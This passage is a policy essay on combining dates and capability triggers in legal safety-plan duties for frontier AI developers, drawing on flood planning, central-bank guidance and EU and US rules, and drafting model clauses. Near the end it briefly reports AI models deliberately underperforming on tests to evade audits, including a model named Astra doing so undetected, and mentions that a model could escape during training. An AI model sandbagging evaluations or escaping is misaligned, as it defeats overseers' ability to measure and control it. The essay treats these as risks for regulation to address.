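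Long lead times make the start date very sensitive to the pace of change. Suppose, with invented figures, that a flood wall will be too low once the sea has risen another 300 millimetres, and that replacing it takes 30 years. If the sea rises by 4.5 millimetres a year, the wall will be high enough for 67 years and work must start within 37. At 6 millimetres a year, it will be high enough for 50 years and work must start within 20. A sea that rises a third faster cuts the time left before work must start by almost half.

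The same calculation works for AI. Suppose a safeguard takes 24 months to put in place and models are five doublings of capability below the danger threshold. If capability doubles every eight months, the developer has to start by month 16. If it doubles every six months, the deadline is month 6, and if it doubles every four months, the developer should have started four months ago. A developer that checked its forecast only once a year could easily miss the deadline for starting. The Environment Agency checks every five years, which is a sixth of the 30 years between choosing an option and having it in operation. For a 24-month safeguard, the equivalent would be a check every four months.

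In plans like this, forecasts matter at least as much as the measured sea level. The Environment Agency's first five-year review of the plan, *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016), found that the sea at Southend had risen by about 4.5 millimetres a year between 1999 and 2014, only slightly above the plan's projection. The agency thought a much faster rate was unlikely. Seven years later it brought the upstream deadline forward by 15 years, citing new and improved climate models. Waiting for tide gauges to confirm the forecasts would have left less time to respond.

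Counting back also lets a planner delay a choice while still preparing for it. The agency originally favoured either upgrading the barrier where it stands or building a new one further downstream. The review found that the costs and benefits of all the options were now much closer, so the agency will keep them all open, reassess them by 2030 and choose by 2040. An AI developer planning security against the strongest states might similarly start early on the work that any design would need and leave the rest until it knows more about the threat.

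The comparison has limits. The sea rises slowly and anyone can measure it, while the best general measure of AI capability is no longer reliable for the strongest models. The flood plan can help an honest planner decide when to start work, but it has no automatic penalty for failing to start. The agency concedes that it "cannot do this alone" and depends on landowners and local authorities for much of the work. A body that can bring a date forward can also postpone it.

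### What dates and conditions do to expectations

A plan also depends on other people acting on it. For example, a supplier of secure hardware will invest sooner if it believes developers will need the equipment. Central banks provide the best evidence on how dates and conditions shape such beliefs, because the prices investors pay reflect what they expect.

By the end of 2008 the US Federal Reserve had cut its main interest rate almost to zero. It couldn't cut much further, so it tried to lower longer-term rates by announcing that the main rate would stay low, a technique called forward guidance. It first gave a date in August 2011, when it said it expected to keep the rate near zero "at least through mid-2013". It later extended this to late 2014 and then to mid-2015. In December 2012 it replaced the date with conditions, saying it expected to keep the rate near zero at least as long as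 unemployment was above 6.5 percent, projected inflation was no higher than 2.5 percent and longer-term inflation expectations were stable (Federal Reserve, 2012).

The first date had a large effect. Femia, Friedman and Sack (2013), in *The Effects of Policy Guidance on Perceptions of the Fed's Reaction Function*, used a regular survey of the big dealers in US government debt. The average chance dealers gave of the first rate rise coming in the second half of 2013 or later rose from 18 percent before the announcement to 78 percent in the next survey. Dealers found the extensions less convincing. After the move to late 2014, they saw a 37 percent chance that the first rise would come after that date, and after the move to mid-2015 they saw a 59 percent chance that it would come after the new date. These dates were about three years away, and the dealers may have thought that nobody could forecast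 that far ahead.

A date on its own is ambiguous. Investors who hear that rates will stay low for longer might conclude that the central bank has become more patient, or that it thinks the economy is in worse trouble, which could discourage them from spending. Femia and colleagues could distinguish these readings because the surveyed dealers also estimated how low unemployment would have to fall before the first rate rise. With inflation at 2 percent, their estimate fell from 7.5 percent in September 2011 to about 6.5 percent after the last extension, so they did read the dates as a sign of patience. Raskin (2013) reached a similar conclusion from the prices of interest rate options.

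The dealers had therefore already worked out the unemployment threshold of December 2012. Stating it openly also let investors adjust without waiting for an announcement. If the recovery slowed, they would expect the threshold to be reached later and longer-term rates would fall, which helps a weak economy.

In *How to signal the future path of interest rates*, Ehrmann, Gaballo and colleagues (2019) compared several advanced economies when interest rates were close to their floor. They measured how strongly two-year government bonds reacted to economic news and how much professional forecasters disagreed about interest rates a year ahead.

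| Guidance | Reaction to news | Disagreement among forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Vague ("an extended period") | About the same as with no guidance | About the same |
| Conditions | Weaker | Roughly halved |
| A distant date | Almost none | Almost none |
| A near date | Much stronger | Slightly greater, if anything |

To explain the odd result in the last row, Ehrmann and colleagues suggest that when a central bank gives weak guidance, investors rely too much on it and too little on their own information, so market prices become less informative and everyone ends up less certain. Campbell (2019), in *Comment on "Can more public information raise uncertainty?"*, advises caution about this finding. The effect also disappears when the central bank is buying bonds at the same time, perhaps because the purchases make its promise more believable.

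In that table, a distant date appears to work best only if the aim is to stop people reacting to news. Chicago Booth Review's *Note to Yellen* (2016) reports that five economists who studied twenty years of Federal Reserve communication thought this was usually a bad aim. Dates led investors to ignore events that should have mattered, and damaged the bank's credibility if it then had to move them. The economists preferred conditions except when a central bank had run out of other tools. More precise guidance can also make markets react more sharply to surprises, according to research described in Wake Forest University's *New economic research suggests less can be more in Federal Reserve announcements* (2026). The article gives the example of a friend who arrives at 12:10, which would worry people if the friend had promised 12:02 but not if they had promised "around noon".

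Ignoring new information because a date has been set would be worse for AI. A developer's promise to introduce a safeguard in 2029 would do harm if it led people to stop tracking how fast models were improving. When a plan states both a date and a condition, the public is also likely to remember the date more than the condition. In July 2015 Janet Yellen, then chair of the Federal Reserve, said she expected to raise rates later that year. She stressed that events could delay or speed up the move, but headlines reported that rates would rise in 2015.

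The unemployment threshold didn't last long either. Unemployment fell faster than the Federal Reserve had expected, while inflation stayed low. In December 2013 the bank said rates would probably stay near zero "well past the time" when unemployment dropped below 6.5 percent. The following March, with unemployment at 6.7 percent, it dropped the threshold and promised to look at a wide range of information instead. In the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chair Yellen's Press Conference* (2014), Yellen explains that the committee could easily tell the economy was far from full employment when unemployment was well above 6.5 percent, but needed more than one indicator once it was close to that level.

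Anthropic had the same experience with its threshold for AI research. But an AI developer that removes a capability trigger also removes the duty that went with it, while the Federal Reserve gave up less when it dropped its number. Its condition only ruled out an early rate rise, and passing it would have allowed a rise without requiring one. The Federal Reserve (2014) could therefore say that its intentions hadn't changed, although one committee member dissented because he doubted that the new wording showed enough commitment to the inflation target.

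### Dates and triggers in AI rules

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has the most detailed mix of dates and triggers in AI. The Code is voluntary, but following it gives developers a recognised way to comply with the binding duties in the EU's AI Act. This has mattered more since 2 August 2026, the date the Act set for the European Commission to gain the power to fine developers of general-purpose AI. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the Code's safety chapter with a statement from its lead drafters, who assumed it would apply to only 5 to 15 companies.

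The Code centres on capability triggers. For each of the main risks, a developer has to set "systemic risk tiers", which are measurable levels "defined in terms of model capabilities", and describe the safeguards each would require. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached, so there is always a next trigger. The Code also contains a stop clause, under which developers "will only proceed" with developing, selling or using a model if they have judged its risks acceptable, with a safety margin for testing errors and safeguard failures.

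The dates mostly determine when the developer has to review its models and framework. It must test its models at "trigger points" that it chooses, which can be moments in time or amounts of computing power. Reaching one requires a test, not a safeguard. The developer must reassess its whole framework every 12 months, or when it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate, "whichever is sooner". It must also update its report on its most capable models at least every six months, unless, for example, the model hasn't changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month.

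"Whichever is sooner" is a simple and useful way to join a date to an event. The developer has to check after a year even if nothing seems to have changed, and sooner if something has. The Code also requires developers to write some of their own triggers. In each model report, they have to list the foreseeable conditions under which their argument for safety would no longer hold, and update the report if one of them occurs.

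California's frontier AI law, SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act combine dates and triggers in a similar way but are less specific about capabilities. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities, but lets them choose those thresholds. The RAISE Act was due to take effect in January 2027 under terms New York's governor agreed when signing it in December 2025. Anthropic's policy is voluntary but commits the company to more frequent public reporting than either law requires.

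| Rule | What the calendar requires | What an event requires |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Framework assessment every 12 months; report on the most capable models every 6 months | Safeguards at each risk tier; new assessment if the old one is in doubt; first incident report within 2 to 15 days |
| SB 53 | Framework review every year; summary of risks from internal use every 3 months, or on another reasonable schedule | Report with each new frontier model; incident report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
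| RAISE Act | Framework review every year | Incident report within 72 hours |
| Anthropic's policy | Risk report every 3 to 6 months | Further reporting when a much more capable model arrives |

The Code sets strict deadlines for reporting incidents, but they start only after something has gone wrong. This reverses the order used in the Swiss levy, where emissions were checked on fixed dates and the results determined whether anything followed. The time allowed under the Code depends on the type of harm. Developers have two days to report serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious injury or damage to property. They must then send updates at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days.

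The Code comes closest to the Thames plan in requiring developers to forecast their progress. For each risk with tiers, a developer must give "estimates of timelines" for when it expects to have a model that goes beyond the highest tier it has reached so far. A planner needs these estimates to count back from the expected date. The developer can give a range of dates or a set of probabilities, but must explain its assumptions. It must also use its best efforts to gather information for the estimates after releasing a model.

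The Code doesn't require developers to count back in this way, however. A developer has to describe the safeguards for the next tier in general terms, but not how long each will take to build or when work will start. It does have to act if risks are likely to become unacceptable "soon", a word the Code doesn't define. A few months' notice might be enough for a filter that takes four months to build, but for security that takes two years, "soon" would have to mean more than two years. The yearly assessment doesn't solve this problem, because it only has to consider how the developer expects to build and use its models over the next 12 months. A developer could follow that schedule and still notice a year too late that it needs a safeguard that takes 24 months to build.

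Triggers written into law can also go out of date. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Only a handful of models had exceeded that threshold when the Act passed, but the people who drafted the Code's safety chapter cite estimates that hundreds will within a few years. They want the Commission to raise the threshold or add a test based on capability. They also want the Code reviewed regularly, such as every two years, with emergency changes in very rare cases. California has taken a step in this direction by requiring its Department of Technology to reconsider the main definitions in the state's law every year from 2027.

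## Could one legal plan duty contain both, and how would it be written?

A legal plan duty could take most of its parts from the EU's Code of Practice and add a step the Code lacks, counting back from a forecast to set a starting date. It would need about seven clauses. The model wording below is illustrative and is not taken from any law or bill.

### The clauses

Safeguards with long lead times get dates.

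> For each safeguard in Schedule A, the developer must start work, demonstrate a working version and bring the safeguard into full use by the dates in the schedule.

Each safeguard has several dates, unlike OpenAI's four-year alignment programme, so that outsiders can see a delay before the last one.

Other safeguards can wait for a trigger.

> Once a model reaches a lower trigger in Schedule B, the developer must start building the safeguards listed there. The developer must show that those safeguards work before releasing a model that has reached the upper trigger.

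The lower trigger is the warning line. The upper trigger is set at the lowest level where the developer and the regulator think serious harm is plausible, so nobody has to know exactly where the danger line is. Schedule B would name each safeguard and the test it must pass, which is easier to check than the "strong argument" that Anthropic recommends. The developer should also have to repeat the test regularly, since the gap in Anthropic's filters went unnoticed for eleven months.

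The next clause joins the two schedules.

> A safeguard is due on its date or when a model reaches its upper trigger, whichever comes first. Until the safeguard is ready, the developer must keep that model encrypted and offline, except for safety tests that the evaluator has approved.

The EU Code uses the same formula for reviewing frameworks, but here it applies to the safeguard itself. The second sentence is a stop clause that covers storage as well as release. OpenAI has shown this is possible. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes the company as saying it deactivated and encrypted the research model involved in the Hugging Face break-in.

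Dates go stale if progress speeds up, so the plan needs a duty to forecast.

> Every three months, the developer must publish, for each upper trigger, the earliest date by which it sees at least a one in ten chance of reaching that trigger. If that date moves earlier, the milestones that depend on it move earlier by the same amount.

The clause uses the one-in-ten date because people tend to plan for the middle of a range, as most groups in the early-warning experiment did. A developer also has a reason to forecast late, since that gives it later deadlines. The evaluator should therefore publish a forecast too, and the earlier of the two should count. If the developer cannot meet the new deadline, it must tell the regulator immediately, and the stop clause applies in the meantime.

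The plan also has to say what happens when the tests are unclear.

> A model counts as having reached a trigger unless the developer shows that the chance is below one in twenty.

Without a probability threshold, "cannot be ruled out" would cover nearly every model, because no test rules anything out completely. In the earlier example of a simple test, a model that failed would need no safeguards because its probability would be only 0.3 percent, but one that passed would need them because its probability would be 15 percent. People will still argue about such probabilities because nobody can calculate them precisely, but the clause determines which side loses if neither can prove its case.

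Developers will want to change the plan, sometimes for good reasons.

> The developer may strengthen the plan at any time. It may postpone a date, raise a trigger or drop a safeguard only with the regulator's consent, and the change may not apply to a model that already exists. The old wording stays public beside the new.

Anthropic says in its roadmap that it will "strive to avoid" making its goals less ambitious just because it can't carry them out. This clause would make that intention enforceable. It would also have limited the change Anthropic made in February 2026, when it removed its threshold for AI research. The company could still have rewritten the threshold for later models, but Claude Opus 4.6 would have remained under the old one.

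None of this works if the developer is the only one who can see the evidence.

> The regulator selects an evaluator, which must have the same access to the developer's models, test results and staff as a senior employee. The evaluator must publish its conclusions, and the developer may remove only details that would help an attacker or a competitor.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, supports something close to this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Two months later the company had begun working with some of these evaluators. Letting the regulator select the evaluator goes further than that commitment, but it removes an obvious conflict of interest.

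### One developer in three futures

Suppose a developer called Alder adopts this plan. Its best model is at 1/32 of the upper trigger, or five doublings below it, and the lower trigger is at a quarter of the upper one. Alder expects capability to double every six months and so reach the upper trigger in month 30, but it sees a one in ten chance of that happening by month 24.

Alder needs 4 months to build misuse filters and 18 months to build strong security for its model weights. The filters can wait for the lower trigger. The security is due by month 24, so work on it has to start by month 6. Alder tests its models every three months.

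| Future | What happens | Filters ready | Security ready | Model held back for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | Capability doubles every 12 months, reaching the upper trigger in month 60 | Month 43 at the latest | Month 24 | No time |
| Sudden jump | A model in month 12 is 12 times as capable as the last one, which puts it at 1.5 times the upper trigger | Month 16 | Month 24 | 12 months |
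| Unclear tests | In month 15, tests place a model anywhere between a twelfth of the upper trigger and twice the upper trigger | Month 19 | Month 24 | 9 months |

If progress is slow, the milestones require Alder to finish its security too early, three years before any model reaches the upper trigger. The money isn't all wasted, because the security also protects today's models, but Alder has to maintain it for three years, and attackers may have changed their methods by then. Alder could ask the regulator for a later date, since by month 12 it has seen one doubling instead of two. The regulator would have to decide whether the slowdown would last, which can be hard, as METR's two doubling times show.

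In the second future, security is due in month 12, a year before its date, because the plan's deadline is the date or the capability trigger, whichever comes first. Alder can't comply, so the stop clause keeps the model offline. The date still shortens the delay. Without it, Alder would have started on security only in month 12 and finished in month 30, and the model would have been offline for 18 months instead of 12.

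The plan doesn't protect anyone during training and the first tests, when Alder doesn't yet know what it has built. Someone could steal the model during that time, or the model could escape. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Amodei wants the law to require a risk assessment whenever a company begins training a frontier model or starts using one internally. That assessment would help only if the assessors had allowed for a twelvefold jump. Alder could also lose its customers during a 12-month hold, so it would press hard for an exemption.

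When test results are unclear, the one-in-twenty clause applies. The range in the table is as wide as the one METR reported for GPT-5.6 Sol. If Alder's forecast is right, its model is at about 18 percent of the upper trigger, so the nine-month hold quite possibly protects nobody. The regulator could ease the burden of the hold by allowing a release to a few approved customers once the filters are ready in month 19, much as OpenAI restricted Astra's cyber abilities. That would relax the plan, because the weights would still have less protection than it requires.

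The problem mostly goes away after month 24, because Alder then has both safeguards and can release doubtful models behind them. But if the missing safeguard were security against the strongest states, it might never be ready, and the clause would become an open-ended pause. Alder's staff would feel the pressure that Karnofsky described at Anthropic to find that the model was safely below the line. The plan can't remove that pressure, but it can give the decision to someone who wouldn't lose money from the decision.

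### Should the dates apply to the hazard itself?

Alder's dates are all for safeguards. A law could instead put dates or limits on the hazard, as climate plans do, by restricting how much computing power developers use or how fast their models improve. Anthropic argues in its roadmap that automated research could outpace safeguards and governments, so "Speed itself could become an important risk factor." Its policy framework on the pace of AI development is due by 15 January 2027.

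*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for legislation, two of which concern speed. As Stanton describes them, the law would impose a waiting period before a much more capable model could help build its successors, and would moderate the rate of progress across the industry. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, which could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026). Anthropic also moved the training of its next model from November to January. Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to a Reuters report cited in *AI* (Parekh, 2026).

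A waiting period combines the two structures, because an event starts it and it ends on a set date. How much it slows progress depends on its length. Suppose that a developer produces a new model every 120 days and that each model does all the research for the next. A 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by 12 percent, to 134 days, and a 90-day wait would lengthen it by 75 percent, to 210 days. The real effect would be smaller, since the previous model could continue the research during the wait. A 14-day wait is useful mainly as time to test a model before it starts work on its successor.

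In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, suggests starting with a temporary pause and then moving to one of several longer-lasting limits. Other researchers would cap the computing power used in training.

| Limit | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | A new model may not help build the next for 60 to 90 days | Older models can continue the research |
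| Lag on research models | AI research may use only models that finished training nine months ago | Auditors must decide what counts as AI research |
| Minimum shares of computing power | 70 percent for customers, 25 percent for published safety research | Most of the extra time comes early, when it is worth least |
| Cap on training | No training run above a set number of operations | Better algorithms get more from the same computing power |
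| Cap on risk | At most a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per company each month | Assessors have to estimate a number that nobody can measure |

The requirement to publish the safety research is useful because regulators would struggle to tell that research from work that makes models more capable. A company that has to publish the results has little reason to pass off capability work as safety research, since it would be paying for work that also benefits its competitors. The AI Futures Project would start with a minimum of about 5 percent and raise it if the arrangement worked.

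The group would ideally prefer the cap on risk, which lets developers go faster when doing so is safe and rewards them for choosing safer designs. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains that such caps are hard to apply because AI assessors have almost no data, whereas aviation regulators have plenty with which to set an acceptable chance of disaster. The figure of 1 percent a month is also far higher than the one in a billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight-hour that American aviation rules allow.

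Caps on training are easier to state, but proposals differ on where to set them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Only four give figures, and their bans start at between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold range. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* defends the lowest figure. A training run of that size costs about a million dollars and uses less compute than some existing near-frontier models did. People could keep using larger models that existed before the agreement.

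Computing power is only a proxy for capability. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, caps training runs but states a preference for limiting what the trained system can do. A fixed cap also loosens as algorithms improve. If they become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example of a normal year, the same computing power achieves nine times as much after two years. To keep its effect, the cap would have to fall by two thirds every year, much like an emissions pathway. The regime in *The Closing Window* (2026) deals with this by restricting research on algorithms as well, which is much more intrusive.

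Checking is difficult too, at least between countries. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that international proposals depend on tools, such as meters built into chips, that aren't yet good enough. Checking may be easier within one country. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could impose limits on American companies with little preparation, because auditors inside the companies could check how they use their computers.

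### What a law can't promise together

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows that if a law fixes the share of computing power that goes to each kind of work, it fixes when new capabilities arrive, but the danger depends on how much the safety research achieves. If the law caps the danger instead, the dates depend on the research. A regulator can promise both the dates and the cap only if it knows that safety research will be productive enough.

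In Gan's main scenario, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous without safety research. Removing that excess means halving the danger about 5.8 times. At the assumed productivity, and with all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work needs about 17 months. Development would last 18 months at full speed, and the lead over foreign rivals allows a 12-month delay, so 30 months are available. The two promises can therefore hold together only if safety research is at least 57 percent as productive as assumed (17 ÷ 30).

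That is a minimum, because some computing power has to go to development. Gan finds a schedule that works at 69 percent, with a year devoted entirely to safety before the original development path is repeated using a smaller share of a much larger stock of computers. At that level of productivity, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed.

These figures are the AI Futures Project's judgements, not measurements, and the model leaves out how rivals would react. The structure of the argument is more useful than the numbers. In the model, if safety research achieves nothing, the minimum shares in the table raise the chance of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points, because people spend longer living with dangerous models. Slowing down helps only if developers use the time well, which is a good reason to pair any limit on pace with milestones for safeguards.

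Alder's plan contains the same conflict. Alder can't promise both that its security will be ready before a dangerous model is and that its product will launch on time. A statute should specify which promise takes priority, and under the stop clause it is security.

### Whose limit?

A company can sensibly put dates for its own safeguards in its own plan, but it makes less sense to put a limit on the hazard there. If one steelmaker cuts its emissions by a tonne, the air contains a tonne less than it otherwise would, whatever other steelmakers do. But when only one AI developer slows down, the dangerous capability still arrives at about the same time. Limits on pace therefore belong in rules that bind every frontier developer at once. In July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading developers, including Amodei, asked the US government to help build the tools for pacing the whole frontier.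 Experts told Nolan that no company could credibly slow down alone.

But the industry shouldn't set the limit by itself. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but notes that Amodei's company is winning the race it wants to slow. A speed limit can protect the company in the lead. Even so, a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026) in September called on developers to negotiate a pacing framework among themselves at once, with outside verification, because legislators might be too slow, though it didn't offer this as a replacement for government action. The 166 experts in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) generally thought that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone.

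### Proving a breach

A regulator can prove that a company missed a dated target with an inspection after the deadline. Proving that a developer ignored a capability trigger is harder, because the regulator has to show what the model could do, and the developer, which wanted to release the model, holds nearly all the evidence. The developer designed and ran the tests, and if a score looks alarming, it can argue that the model had memorised the answers.

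Good drafting can turn much of this into plain breaches. If Alder skips a test that was due in month 15, publishes no forecast or refuses the evaluator access, nobody needs to establish how capable its models are. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework, published in June, takes this approach in one option, which lets a government agency act only on a closed list of violations (Anthropic, 2026). A developer would be in violation if it hadn't completed the required reports, or if its evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or had too little time or access. The last item on the list is a finding that the developer's models pose a significant risk of catastrophe even with their safeguards, and that finding would have to come from the developer or the evaluator, not the agency.

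That protects companies from an arbitrary regulator, but it doesn't cover the grey zone. Jurkovic and colleagues, for example, criticised the evidence in Anthropic's August report but didn't find a significant risk, so their review would give the agency nothing to act on. Under the one-in-twenty clause, Anthropic would have had to produce better evidence or treat the trigger as reached. Anthropic would be subject to the law it proposes, so its preference for a short list isn't surprising.

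An evaluator is probably the best judge of the facts, because it has access to the models and can reach a view in weeks. But it has no power to stop a release, and it may depend on the developer for money. Anthropic concedes that a mature profession of independent evaluators doesn't exist yet and worries that companies will shop for lenient ones. It suggests a common fund to pay evaluators, official ratings, and random assignment in high-stakes cases.

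Amodei would give governments a power that evaluators lack, which is to block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable. But a government might use this power against a company it dislikes. The AI Futures Project thinks that decisions based on judgements of risk are easier to abuse than limits on computing power, which would apply equally to all frontier companies. To guard against such abuse, Amodei proposes a well-defined procedure with published reasons, or at least no secret ones.

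Courts are more independent but much slower. The dispute over the Swiss heating levy ended 32 months after the increase that caused it. At the pace METR has measured since 2023, AI time horizons would double seven times in that period. One of Anthropic's options would make the agency go to court for every remedy except temporary measures when a catastrophe is imminent, which would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld them.

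In a workable arrangement, the evaluator would report the facts, the regulator would decide within perhaps 30 days while the model stays offline, and a court would review the decision afterwards. A missed date could lead directly to a fine. Anthropic would raise fines with repeated violations and with a company's worldwide revenue, which is sensible, but a developer might still treat a fine as a cost of launching early. Holding back the model is a stronger penalty because the company can't pay to avoid it.

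Victims could also sue. The EU's due diligence directive originally had common rules on civil liability, but the 2026 amendments removed them, leaving 27 sets of national rules (ClientEarth, *CSDDD after the Omnibus I*, 2026). ClientEarth, an environmental law group, also warns that a company that publishes a climate plan and doesn't act on it may face claims that it misled people. An AI developer that ignored its published safety plan could face similar claims. But such lawsuits come after the harm, so they are a poor substitute for a regulator when the harm is irreversible.

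### One duty or two?

The dates and triggers for an AI safeguard have to be in the same plan. If the safeguard is due at a date or a trigger, whichever comes first, but one regulator enforces the dates and another enforces the triggers, neither would know when it was due. Whether a company's AI plan and its climate plan should come from the same duty is a separate question.

A general duty in company law could require any large company that creates a severe risk to adopt a plan, carry it out and report on it. The board, which can move money between projects, would have to approve the plan. The duty would also cover hazards that nobody has thought to regulate yet. But a clause broad enough to cover both a cement works and an AI laboratory could set few requirements specific to either. The climate part needs emissions figures in tonnes, base years and a carbon budget, while the AI part needs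 capability tests and a way to hold back a product.

Company law also tends to select companies by size. According to ClientEarth, the amended directive applies to EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and a turnover above €1.5 billion. It would cover a large supermarket chain but not a European developer with 2,000 employees that trained a frontier model. Anthropic's framework would cover developers that use more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. This could still miss a small company that trained a dangerous model cheaply, so Anthropic suggests that a capability threshold may eventually be needed.

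AI law is therefore the better place for the combined plan, though it is unsettled, especially in the United States. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes one developer's blueprint for writing the state laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal law and then barring states from setting different rules. Anthropic opposes overriding state laws unless the federal regime is at least as strong as the strictest measures in Anthropic's own framework. Democrats take control of Congress in January and want to regulate AI, but one professor of public affairs told Stanton to expect a presidential veto.

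A government that buys a lot of AI could require a combined plan from developers seeking its large contracts, without waiting for a general statute. Gupta, Lecavalier and colleagues (2026), in *Who is Planning for Net Zero?*, note that a company seeking Canadian government contracts worth more than $25 million must take part in a programme that involves writing a climate plan. A similar condition for AI wouldn't bind a developer willing to lose the contract.

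Two separate duties can still share a few clauses. A climate plan would benefit from the rule that old targets stay public beside new ones, and both kinds of plan need an obligation to carry out the plan as well as write it.

### Objections to a plan duty

Developers will say that a legal plan is too rigid for a technology that changes every few months. Anthropic gave up listing controls for future models for this reason. Under the model clauses, a developer can strengthen its plan without asking anyone, but it is harder to deal with a new safeguard that might be better or worse than the one in the schedule. The evaluator could approve such substitutions within two weeks, though this would still delay some good ideas. That delay seems acceptable for safeguards against mass casualties, but perhaps not for every item on a long list of security improvements, so the schedules should be short.

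A duty can also produce little but paperwork. The EU's climate duty carried this risk because authorities were to supervise the design of plans but not their execution. The best protection is to test results, such as whether a filter stops an evaluator's jailbreaks. Companies may then try to game the tests, for instance by training a model to underperform on them. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably catch this by giving the model extra training on the tested tasks and by searching the company's research for signs of deliberate underperformance. These checks become harder to rely on as models get better at underperforming undetected, as Astra did in some of OpenAI's tests.

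The objection about rivals is more serious. A law removes the problem among domestic developers, since every covered developer in the country has to meet the same conditions, but it doesn't bind foreign ones. Gan uses estimates from the AI Futures Project that the leading country is four to eight months ahead and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. If every leading developer in the country were in the same position, a 12-month hold like Alder's would use up the whole lead.

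There are two good replies. Amodei argues that a country can pace its own developers and keep its lead if it also restricts chip exports, blocks remote access to data centres and protects its models from theft and copying. The AI Futures Project adds that foreign developers learn partly by copying or stealing from the leaders, so a slower leader slows them. This second reply weakens as the leader protects its models better, because its pace then has less effect on other developers. Neither reply would help much against a rival that could reach the frontier unaided. The regulator might then have to relax the plan. It should do so openly and for all developers, instead of leaving each to invoke an escape clause.

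The most awkward precedent is the EU's deletion of its own plan duty, Article 22, which Gupta and colleagues call "arguably the only regulation globally" of its kind. But planning rules in a broader sense are common. They counted 214 policies that require or recommend climate plans or targets, in 36 of the 37 jurisdictions they examined, and 142 of the policies apply to companies. In November 2025 the European Ombudsman found maladministration in how the Commission had prepared the amendments deleting the EU duty, because it had not carried out the required impact assessment and public consultation. One law professor quoted by ClientEarth warns that if a court annulled the amendments, the original duty could come back.

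The long wait before companies had to comply gave opponents years to get rid of the duty before it had produced anything. An AI law could set its first dates much sooner. Anthropic's framework, for instance, would require developers to engage an independent evaluator within six months of the law's enactment. If the first security milestones fell due in the same period, at least some of the safeguards would already be built if the law were later repealed.
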